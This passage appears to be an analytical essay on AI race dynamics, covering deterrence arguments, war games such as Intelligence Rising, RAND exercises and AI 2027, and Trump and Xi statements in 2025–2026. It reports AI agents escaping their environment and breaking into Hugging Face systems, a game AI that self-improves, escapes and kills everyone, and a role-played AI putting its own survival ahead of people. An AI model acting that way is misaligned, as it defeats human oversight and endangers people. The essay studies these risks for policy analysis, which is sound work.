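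These estimates show why political will matters if it leads to an agreement, but they leave out the possibility that alarmed governments will try harder to win. Advocates who make this argument want officials to understand that superintelligence is possible and near, that AI will speed up its own development, that companies cannot reliably control it, and that nobody else is dealing with the danger. Aschenbrenner believes nearly all of this, so an official could accept the whole message and then vote to fund the Commission's programme. The advocates reply that earlier warnings backfired because they came without specific requests, and that advocates can now ask for particular laws and international limits. Those requests should help if officials remember them along with the warning.

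A reader of Landau-Taylor's essay commented that more and more people are noticing what AI can do, whether or not anyone campaigns about it. If so, advocates cannot keep governments ignorant by staying silent, and they mostly influence which part of the argument officials hear first.

### Waiting for a shock

Some advocates expect an accident or a startling demonstration to persuade people for them. Anton Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons to doubt this. Near-misses rarely make national headlines, and AI may reduce hiring too gradually for any single month to seem alarming. Investigators may not discover that AI helped with a cyberattack until politicians have moved on. The first shock may also be something like a faked video of a politician, which could draw in people whose priorities have little to do with advanced AI. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, which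 France built in the 1930s to defend against Germany. France had heeded the warning but prepared for the wrong attack, and in 1940 the German army went around the fortifications.

Leicht also thinks the first shock will matter most, since politicians will have taken positions before the next one. That seems too strong. Churchill heard about the atomic bomb years before it existed, saw it used in 1945, and still changed his mind about nuclear weapons when he learned what hydrogen bombs could do. The history of the bomb suggests that a shock may demonstrate how powerful a technology is but reveal much less about whether its owner can control it. Hiroshima fully convinced Stalin of the bomb's power, and he responded with a crash programme. The first Soviet test similarly strengthened the case in Washington for the hydrogen bomb.

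A smaller shock came in 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. An advocate briefing ministers' advisers in Europe at the time found that they took cyberattacks more seriously but rarely went on to consider loss of control. Some asked whether the model was just hype. European politicians became more eager to have their own AI, and safety seemed to become a lower priority for them. This is one person's account, but it fits Leicht's warning that a shock can draw attention to the wrong issue.

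### What briefings have achieved

Most of the evidence about briefings comes from the people who give them. The campaign group ControlAI reports that one employee in Canada persuaded members of several parties to sign its statement on extinction risk, and that parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, compared with a handful in early 2023. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers test advanced systems for loss of control before releasing them, although the administration, from Hawley's own party, was moving the other way.

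These cases count against Landau-Taylor, because lawmakers who came to take AI seriously asked for caution. But there are few of them, and it is hard to tell how much the briefings contributed. Research on political persuasion gives little reason to expect much from a single meeting. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Most officials also hear more from industry than from anyone else. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI, 84 of them with companies or their lobbyists.

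Campaigners count the officials they meet, the signatures they collect and the public statements that follow. These counts don't show whether a minister who comes to believe in superintelligence becomes more eager to restrain it or to own it. Surveying officials about both aims, before and after a briefing, would be a cheap way to learn whether Landau-Taylor is right.

### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

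The case for racing depends on the claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. James Fearon wrote the fullest reply, in a chapter of the Perry World House collection. He argues that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need either to destroy all its weapons before the rival could use them or to build an almost perfect defence. Disarming the rival would require finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success.

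A defender could use fairly simple countermeasures, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, adding decoys, or choosing its moves by tossing coins so that no intelligence could predict them before the order went out. If AI made missile submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Soviet planners responded to Reagan's missile defence programme in much the same way in 1987.

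Fearon points out that nuclear weapons protect North Korea from invasion by countries with far larger economies. He concludes that even if AI made one country enormously richer, that country still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He also considers the reply that a superintelligence might do something nobody has thought of, such as controlling the minds of enemy generals. He writes that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to get it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power, and the rational course would be to destroy all such work everywhere. This is a good answer to a citizen, but it may not persuade a president who expects to hold that power.

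Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest but leaves several gaps:

- Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so his reasoning gives them no protection unless a nuclear power defends them.
- A rival needs time to prepare its countermeasures. Many of them are possible with present technology, but a government that ignored the danger until the last few months might not have them ready.
- Fearon grants that if one side alone had AI that could disable the other's military networks, it could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. He gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example of where better AI targeting might matter.

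The last of these would fall well short of world domination, but it could still be enough to make a leader race.

### Whether anyone could keep a lead

Even if a large enough lead would be decisive, a country might be unable to gain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that there may be no single level of ability at which AI starts to dominate everything weaker. In their example, a state with level-30 AI might overpower one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, staying far ahead would be harder than catching up.

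Espionage makes a large lead even harder to maintain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, whose highest level would keep out the best-resourced state hackers. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a company could not reach the higher levels in a few months. A rival that cannot steal a model may still be able to train its own on the model's answers to customers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could erase the American lead, though he thinks better security could prevent it. AI might help provide that security, but it will also help the thieves.

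Armies also take time to use new ideas. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, but a country would need a great deal of robotic labour before it gained the military advantage. Superhuman hacking needs no factories, so it is the more plausible way for a short lead to become decisive. Disconnecting nuclear systems from networks would limit the damage, but a modern army cannot disconnect everything it uses.

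An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly produces a much better one, could overcome most of these obstacles. Whether one happens depends mainly on whether better algorithms keep making the next improvement easier to find or improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and nobody knows which is more likely. The evidence makes a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival doubtful but does not rule it out, so a leader who wants a reason to race can still find one.

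Racing could also destroy the safety that Aschenbrenner hopes a lead would provide. *Against Racing to AGI* uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as the most capable AI they have built is within the range they know how to control. Tests can show that they are about to leave that range, but this helps only if they can stop. A country with a two-year lead might be able to stop, but if a lead of months could decide everything, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, a six-month pause would mean giving up the advantage it had raced to get. The more decisive leaders think each month is, the less likely they are to use their lead for safety.

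Fearon worries more that AGI will help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons or spread distrust on a large scale. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, but he expects cooperation to be extremely difficult because the same technology has so many peaceful uses. Officials who hear about this danger learn that AI is powerful, but the danger gives neither government much reason to want AI first.

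## War games about a race to superintelligence

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on how a president's decisions change when he or she believes superintelligence is near, so war games are a rough substitute. Players take the parts of governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. In games about AI, players have to act as if powerful systems are coming within a few years, even if they doubt it.

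### Intelligence Rising

The game with the longest record began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two Oxford researchers tried out a free-form role-play about AI strategy. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from 30 early events. By then a workshop in Oxford had turned the role-play into a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising.

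Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues set out the rules of the game in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, all the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the combined results. A team can take only two policy actions a turn, of any kind it likes, and it divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. A session lasts four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that attempts to shorten it had not worked.

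Most players have had some knowledge of the subject. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* mentions successive groups of AI doctoral students and sessions at leading AI laboratories. Such players are more likely than most heads of state to have heard the arguments about loss of control.

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies on what the three senior facilitators recalled in a structured interview. According to an earlier version by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. In about a third of the recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip plants. Teams signed international agreements, but some then broke them.

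TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in September 2025, describes a war game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That is plausible, since China has less to lose from a war that wrecks Taiwan's chip factories if it cannot buy the chips. Human-level AI was within reach by 2027, and nobody had spent anything that turn on safety research. Gruetzemacher warned the players that a catastrophe was only a matter of time unless they found a way to work together, but they kept racing. One team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

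The ending is weak evidence about the real world, because the game's creators think very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous, and they wrote the rules accordingly. TIME makes this point, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may have biased the game. The players' conduct is more interesting, because they neglected safety even though the rules made that disastrous and the moderator had told them so. They were also suspicious of one another, so some may have preferred a joint halt and seen no way to get one. If so, the Paris game was a trust dilemma, which a stronger warning about the danger would not have solved.

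The finding that no team ever delayed has bigger problems than its small sample. The 43 games were not independent trials, since they shared a set of rules and a few facilitators. If they had been independent, zero delays would make a true rate above about 7 per cent unlikely. Players who came to see how the AI race turns out may also find it dull to stop the race, and they lose nothing if humanity dies in the game.

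Some games went better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate against their immediate interests, and that the best chance came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing on a treaty with real verification and enforcement. This approach is close to what Bohr recommended in 1944. The rules would also lead one to expect early diplomacy to work better. A team that uses one of its two actions on diplomacy has only one left for everything else, and late in the game that includes the most urgent crises.

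### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's exercises, players instead act as advisers to an American president. They meet for two hours, and no other team plays China. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players a run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

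In a scenario called Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game. The players often favoured more capital for AI companies, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data.

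How far the players wanted to go depended on their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Players who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China.

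This is the most useful published result on the effects of conviction, because it separates two beliefs that campaigners often treat as one. But the players already held their beliefs before the game. Someone who worries about AI safety may have been readier to negotiate with Beijing even before hearing of AGI, in which case the belief did not cause the recommendation. Predd and colleagues also describe tendencies among the players without counting how many held each view.

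The exercise ends once the advisers have given their advice, and China's moves are scripted. It can show that some Americans would offer an entente, but not whether a Chinese team would accept one or how long it would last. It also doesn't show what a president would do with divided advice, such as Truman received on the hydrogen bomb before settling the matter in seven minutes.

Other RAND scenarios begin with a disaster. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which the players form a committee of the National Security Council and must respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Loss of control has already happened, so the players don't need to be persuaded that it is possible. This scenario also differs from Two Moonshots in nearly every other way, so comparing the players' advice in the two is not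 a good test of what fear does.

RAND has also run exercises on AI safety and cyber misuse in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that the officials wanted international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Governments also depended on what the developer chose to tell them. The exercises did not simulate a race between great powers, but the result supports the Intelligence Rising facilitators' point that players who wait for the emergency to start negotiating usually run out of time.

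### The "AI 2027" exercise

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group that made it, also runs a tabletop exercise for outside groups. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, including one as the American president, one as the chief of staff and one representing everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI advanced at the speed in the scenario whatever the players thought of the forecast.

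Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which produced an AI that wished people no harm but would put its own survival ahead of theirs. Rolling dice is a clever way to keep the danger uncertain, but a person still has to invent the superintelligence's plans, and Adler admits that a real one would have better ideas. The outcome can therefore depend on that player's imagination. In one session, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with their makers', but they declined to build more powerful successors because they did not expect to control them.

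Two variations of the exercise come closest to testing the effect of a leader's beliefs. In the first, the organisers made the American government much more frightened of AI, and more competent, than they expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, they made China the frightened and competent one instead. China considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

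A player in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed the pause, China could expect to lose the race otherwise, so it was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. Its counterproposal attracted no support, even from economic partners such as Brazil, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second game, China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in compute, but it had nothing to offer an American government that was winning and unafraid. One of the exercise's designers thought China could have played more boldly. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to act.

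In the second game someone destroyed data centres with conventional missiles, an attack much like those envisaged under MAIM. The strikes removed a large part of the world's compute, so a month of Taiwan's chip production became a bigger share of what remained, and Taiwan became more valuable.

China in the second game held both beliefs, and it sought restraint while trying to catch up, which a rival could easily have taken for simply racing. The two games suggest that a frightened leader does far more good in the country that is ahead than in the one behind. But these are two sessions, known mainly from one participant, and in each the organisers decided in advance who would be afraid. They show what a cautious American president might achieve, but not whether learning about superintelligence would make a president cautious.

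### What the players do not face

Organisers also choose what a game is about. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the exercise adapted to their cause. *AGI animals wargame* reports that great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode their efforts. They had wanted to study animal advocacy, and the rivalry seems to have come from the scenario they borrowed. Players in these games accept that AI will be powerful, and usually also that two states are competing for it.

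Real leaders have voters, parties and reputations to think about. Intelligence Rising uses dice to decide elections, which adds uncertainty but gives players little reason to care how the public would see a concession. It is unclear which way this biases the results. In the nuclear cases, domestic politics mostly made restraint harder. Truman had critics on the right, and Reagan had promised the public not to give up missile defence. On that evidence, real presidents might race more readily than players do. But they would also have families and cities to lose, and months to think, which could make them more careful.

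Some governments have played such games. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began planning for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. Sullivan left office believing that the darker view of AI might be right, and that there was no point in winning a race without safety. He has not disclosed how the exercises ended. The results would be better evidence than any published game, because the players were the people who would have had to advise the president.

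Published evidence is also thin compared with the number of games played. RAND now counts hundreds of simulations, but its reports draw on only a few runs of each scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) has one of the largest samples, with ten exercises and 119 participants.

### A better test

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe "alternative conditions" war games, in which organisers compare decisions made in different circumstances. Their own game is mainly for teaching, but organisers could use its rules to make such comparisons. The most important condition to vary is what the players believe.

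Before play, each government team could receive an intelligence estimate that gave the first owner of superintelligence either an 80 or a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, and put the chance of losing control at either 40 or 2 per cent. Each of the four combinations would be used in a quarter of the games. If Landau-Taylor is right about governments, teams given the higher estimate of advantage should race more, however dangerous the technology looks. If safety advocates are right, teams given the higher estimate of danger should show restraint, even if they expect the winner to dominate. The games in which both estimates were high would be the most informative, because the two views predict different behaviour there.

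This would take a feasible number of games. Suppose that teams race in 80 per cent of games under one estimate and 40 per cent under the other. Organisers would need about 23 games on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Every game would test both beliefs at once, so 48 games would be enough, with 12 for each combination. If the games had RAND's usual length and number of players, they would take about 1,250 player hours, fewer than Girven had already reported. Detecting a drop from 80 to 60 per cent would take more than 160 games.

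The organisers would have to settle several other things:

- They should decide before the first game what counts as racing, an attack, an offer of agreement and a broken agreement, and have people who have not seen the estimates judge the transcripts.
- They should ask players privately what they believe, before and after play, because a briefing that says 40 per cent will not make everyone believe 40 per cent.
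- In some games the two governments should receive different estimates, since a leader may become convinced long before a rival does.
- Some games should start five years before superintelligence instead of nine months, to see whether early talks succeed where late ones fail.
- One player could act as the political opposition, with the power to remove a president who seemed to be losing to China.

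The results also depend on who plays. Students and researchers are easier to recruit than serving officials, and an American who plays China's leader mostly shows what Americans expect of Beijing. A few games with Chinese officials playing China's side would be as useful as a great many without them, though each government might be reluctant to let the other watch.

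## Trump and Xi on superintelligence, 2025–2026

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump had to respond. His answers, and the steadier official language of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, are the best public evidence of what the two men believe about AI. War games are less useful for this because their organisers decide in advance which government will be afraid of AI. Public statements are still imperfect evidence, because leaders also use them to bargain with each other and to please voters.

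### American policy in 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", an order that made global dominance in AI a goal of American policy. In February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Rendall and colleagues write that the administration's cost-cutting office set out to dismiss every federal employee on probation, including most of the government's AI staff.

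The White House plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". It described victory in mostly commercial terms, with the country that had the largest AI industry setting the world's standards and collecting the economic and military benefits. The plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for tests of whether advanced models threatened national security. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which gives government scientists a shared AI platform, and in his order he compared the mission's urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission was meant to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, whereas the project that the US-China Commission had asked for a year earlier was meant to acquire AGI.

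Late in 2025 Trump also decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which are powerful but not its best. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, but a president who expected a decisive contest within a few years would want China to have as few good chips as possible. The record for 2025 therefore suggests that the government wanted to beat China in an important industry, but it offers little evidence of belief in anything like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

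### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment the company was running them in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the alarm inside the leading companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend) well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk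 and Sam Altman publicly agreed.

The same companies were also showing how powerful their systems had become. Within a few days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Officials who followed the news heard that AI was astonishingly powerful and that its makers might not be able to control it. Mathematicians could check the proof behind the first claim, but the second rested mostly on the makers' own judgement and one alarming incident.

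Trump answered Amodei on 13 September, while watching a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but did not say what they would be. Later that day he denied playing down the risks and said that AI would do much more good than bad. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made roughly the same argument in 2024, though he took the risks far more seriously than Trump did.

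AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that he went further the next day, calling the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and saying that the country needed only a strong president, which it had "in spades". On this view, the danger is a weak leader. A president who believes this has no reason to fear his own country's AI, and some reason to want more control over it himself.

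There was reason to suspect the companies' motives. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants stricter rules, noted that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite, and that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bores still concluded that the government should regulate the companies. Trump gave no reason to think the engineers were wrong about the technology.

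Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". These are separate arguments. The first is that China won't pause, which would be enough to justify racing in a trust dilemma. The second is that losing to China would outweigh everything else, and a leader who believed this would race even if China did pause. In the two-state game described earlier, a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe (A = L) should race alone at any risk below 50 per cent.

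So persuading the administration that Hubinger was right might not have been enough. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could deter a leader who expected only a modest lead, but not one who believed what Bessent said.

Bessent's claim that China would not pause was a prediction, and it resembles the answer that settled the hydrogen bomb question for Truman in 1950. In both cases, the official assumed the other side would refuse before it had turned down a serious offer. Bessent, however, was due to discuss AI with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, so he had a chance to ask.

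Congress was somewhat more receptive. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he also refused to give up the American lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development. Neither offered concrete steps. On 29 September the company heads had lunch with Trump and signed an accord. When a journalist asked afterwards whether it was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah" (transcript in Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). Asked what his intelligence officials thought a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked instead about its potential benefits for medicine.

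### The speech at the United Nations

On 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI published a report on the Hugging Face incident. The report warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The next day, less than an hour after Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

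Trump's one argument against the warnings was that they came from people who had been wrong before. He said that those who now predicted that AI would kill everyone had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 2018 UN report he had in mind estimated when warming would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius, not when everyone would die, and the world has warmed since. The two groups are also different, since most of the people who had asked for a slowdown that month ran AI companies or worked for them.

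Trump also announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he had asked his social media followers a few days earlier to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. By December the White House had adopted the abbreviation "SI". The menu on the web page for its *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" as a top priority.

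Trump's new name for AI makes him harder to interpret, because he uses "superintelligence" for the whole industry, including products already on sale, while researchers reserve it for systems that nobody has yet built. He told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, citing Fox News). This repeated, under the new label, what he had said in Ireland, so it is not evidence that he had come to expect an intelligence explosion.

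Two other remarks in the speech better show how important he thinks AI is. He called it amazing, "but we have to be careful", and he refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". This belief that AI will be transformative implies a very large prize, though not necessarily one that a single country can keep.

### Which belief Trump's words show

If Trump means what he says, he believes that AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage and does not believe that people will lose control of it. This combination of beliefs is the most likely to produce racing. There are at least three other explanations for his statements, and they lead to different expectations of what he will do.

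The commercial explanation has the most support. Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) describes Trump as staking his economic policy on the AI industry, whose investment has driven growth and share prices, two measures he watches closely. On 4 December he was in Phoenix to celebrate the expansion of a factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips and has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States. A president with these priorities would oppose a slowdown even if he did not believe AI would bring a decisive advantage.

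That morning Trump had defended Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whom senators had just questioned about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China. Huang had left the company after acknowledging an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies, and Trump had urged the board to bring him back. Trump said Huang needed protection and that chips were "the most powerful weapon in the world", in the wording of One News Page's *Trump Defends Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* (2026) has the same phrase in its Russian headline.

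This is Trump's strongest statement that AI is a military matter, and he made it to help Huang keep his job. The episode doesn't settle whether he meant it. A president who really thought of chips as the most powerful weapon might have worried more about a possible security breach at the company that designs them. But General Groves, who certainly believed in the bomb, insisted in 1943 on clearing Oppenheimer for the Manhattan Project over the objections of security officers, because he thought the project could not do without him. Trump likewise told the board that Huang was essential to American progress in AI.

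Electoral motives explain less of Trump's support for data centres. AI was an issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, and politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, which many towns were trying to block. Trump kept supporting them, and defended them again on 20 November, just after his party lost its majority in Congress. Rosenberg (2026), in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*, quotes him threatening "a tremendous tax" on companies that build them in other countries. If he had been following the voters, he would have changed his position before the election, or at least after it. The threat is consistent with wanting to keep computing power in the United States, although he has often used tariffs to bring back other industries too.

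Bargaining is the hardest motive to rule out. Trump made his September remarks days before Xi's visit. If he had agreed with Amodei that the United States needed to slow down, Xi could have asked for something in return for China slowing down too. So a leader who privately wanted limits might deny it in public. The agreements the two governments made in 2026 are better evidence of what the leaders wanted than their speeches, which can't settle the question.

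Trump has at least been consistent, which is some evidence of conviction. Over nearly three months he said much the same thing to golf reporters, to the General Assembly and on the White House lawn, while company heads, a UN panel and Geoffrey Hinton were all saying something else. Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Trump's motives also favor the same course, so he has rarely had to choose between them. In one case where commerce and rivalry conflicted, the sale of H200 chips, he chose commerce. He made that choice before the events of 2026, however, and his view of the stakes may have changed since.

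Statements like Trump's do not reliably predict a crash programme. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia published a national AI strategy two years later but remained far behind the United States and China. Whether or not Putin believed what he said, he lacked the means to act on it, which Trump has.

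The events of September are discouraging for safety advocates, but they do not refute their expectation that leaders who understand the threat will be cautious, because Trump does not accept that there is one. Warnings from the people best placed to know failed to convince him of the threat, even though the technology was plainly advancing. He accepted only what the warnings implied about AI's power.

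### Xi's public position

Xi's public statements on AI have been less blunt than "whoever wins AI wins". They come mainly from prepared speeches and state media summaries of closed meetings, which are better evidence of the official line than of what he expects. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI was a strategic technology that would lead the current technological revolution. In April 2025 he told it that AI was bringing unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for laws, early-warning systems and emergency plans to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

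Chinese officials often stress human control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. In November 2024 he and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, headquartered in Shanghai.

"Control" can mean several things in Beijing, though. Chinese rules cover recommendation algorithms and training data, and require companies to label AI-generated content. These rules help the party control what citizens see, and a government could want them without fearing that AI might escape human control. A 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee comes closer to researchers' worries, listing the danger that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control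 from people. The committee does not speak for Xi, but an official Chinese body's willingness to list this danger is notable.

China's spending priorities are mostly in applying AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. The party's proposals that autumn for the next five-year plan included seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The state also supports AI through local governments and cheap electricity, so total support is larger, but the fund is far smaller than the $200 billion that China hypothetically spends on AGI in a single year in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

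In July 2025 Xi complained of excess enthusiasm, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A leader planning a crash programme might also object to provinces wasting chips, but he would be expected to gather the chips into one national project, and there was no public sign of one.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it means to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies,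 and Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is a good reason to distrust the story but does not show that it is false, since an interested party can be right. Some evidence points towards a race. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, using a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose systems. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, says it wants to build AGI, and its founder was among the business leaders Xi invited to a meeting in February 2025. That September the head of Alibaba said his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, a mild version of the secrecy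 that Rendall and colleagues looked for. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which no state does with a weapon it expects to decide a war.

American officials often say that China is close behind. AsiaOne gives several estimates. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put China three to six months behind in 2025, and in 2026 the Commerce Department put one leading DeepSeek model about eight months behind. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought in August that Chinese companies might dominate by the end of 2026 or during 2027. In September the American government accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own on those models' answers, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy had called a similar accusation, made in April, baseless.

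None of this is evidence that China's leaders want to be first. A government would encourage copying a rival's products if it expected second place to be nearly as good, and Karl Mueller thinks China's leaders might see AGI that way. A state that believed the first superintelligence would disarm everyone else could not be content to follow eight months behind. It would need to leap ahead or stop the leader.

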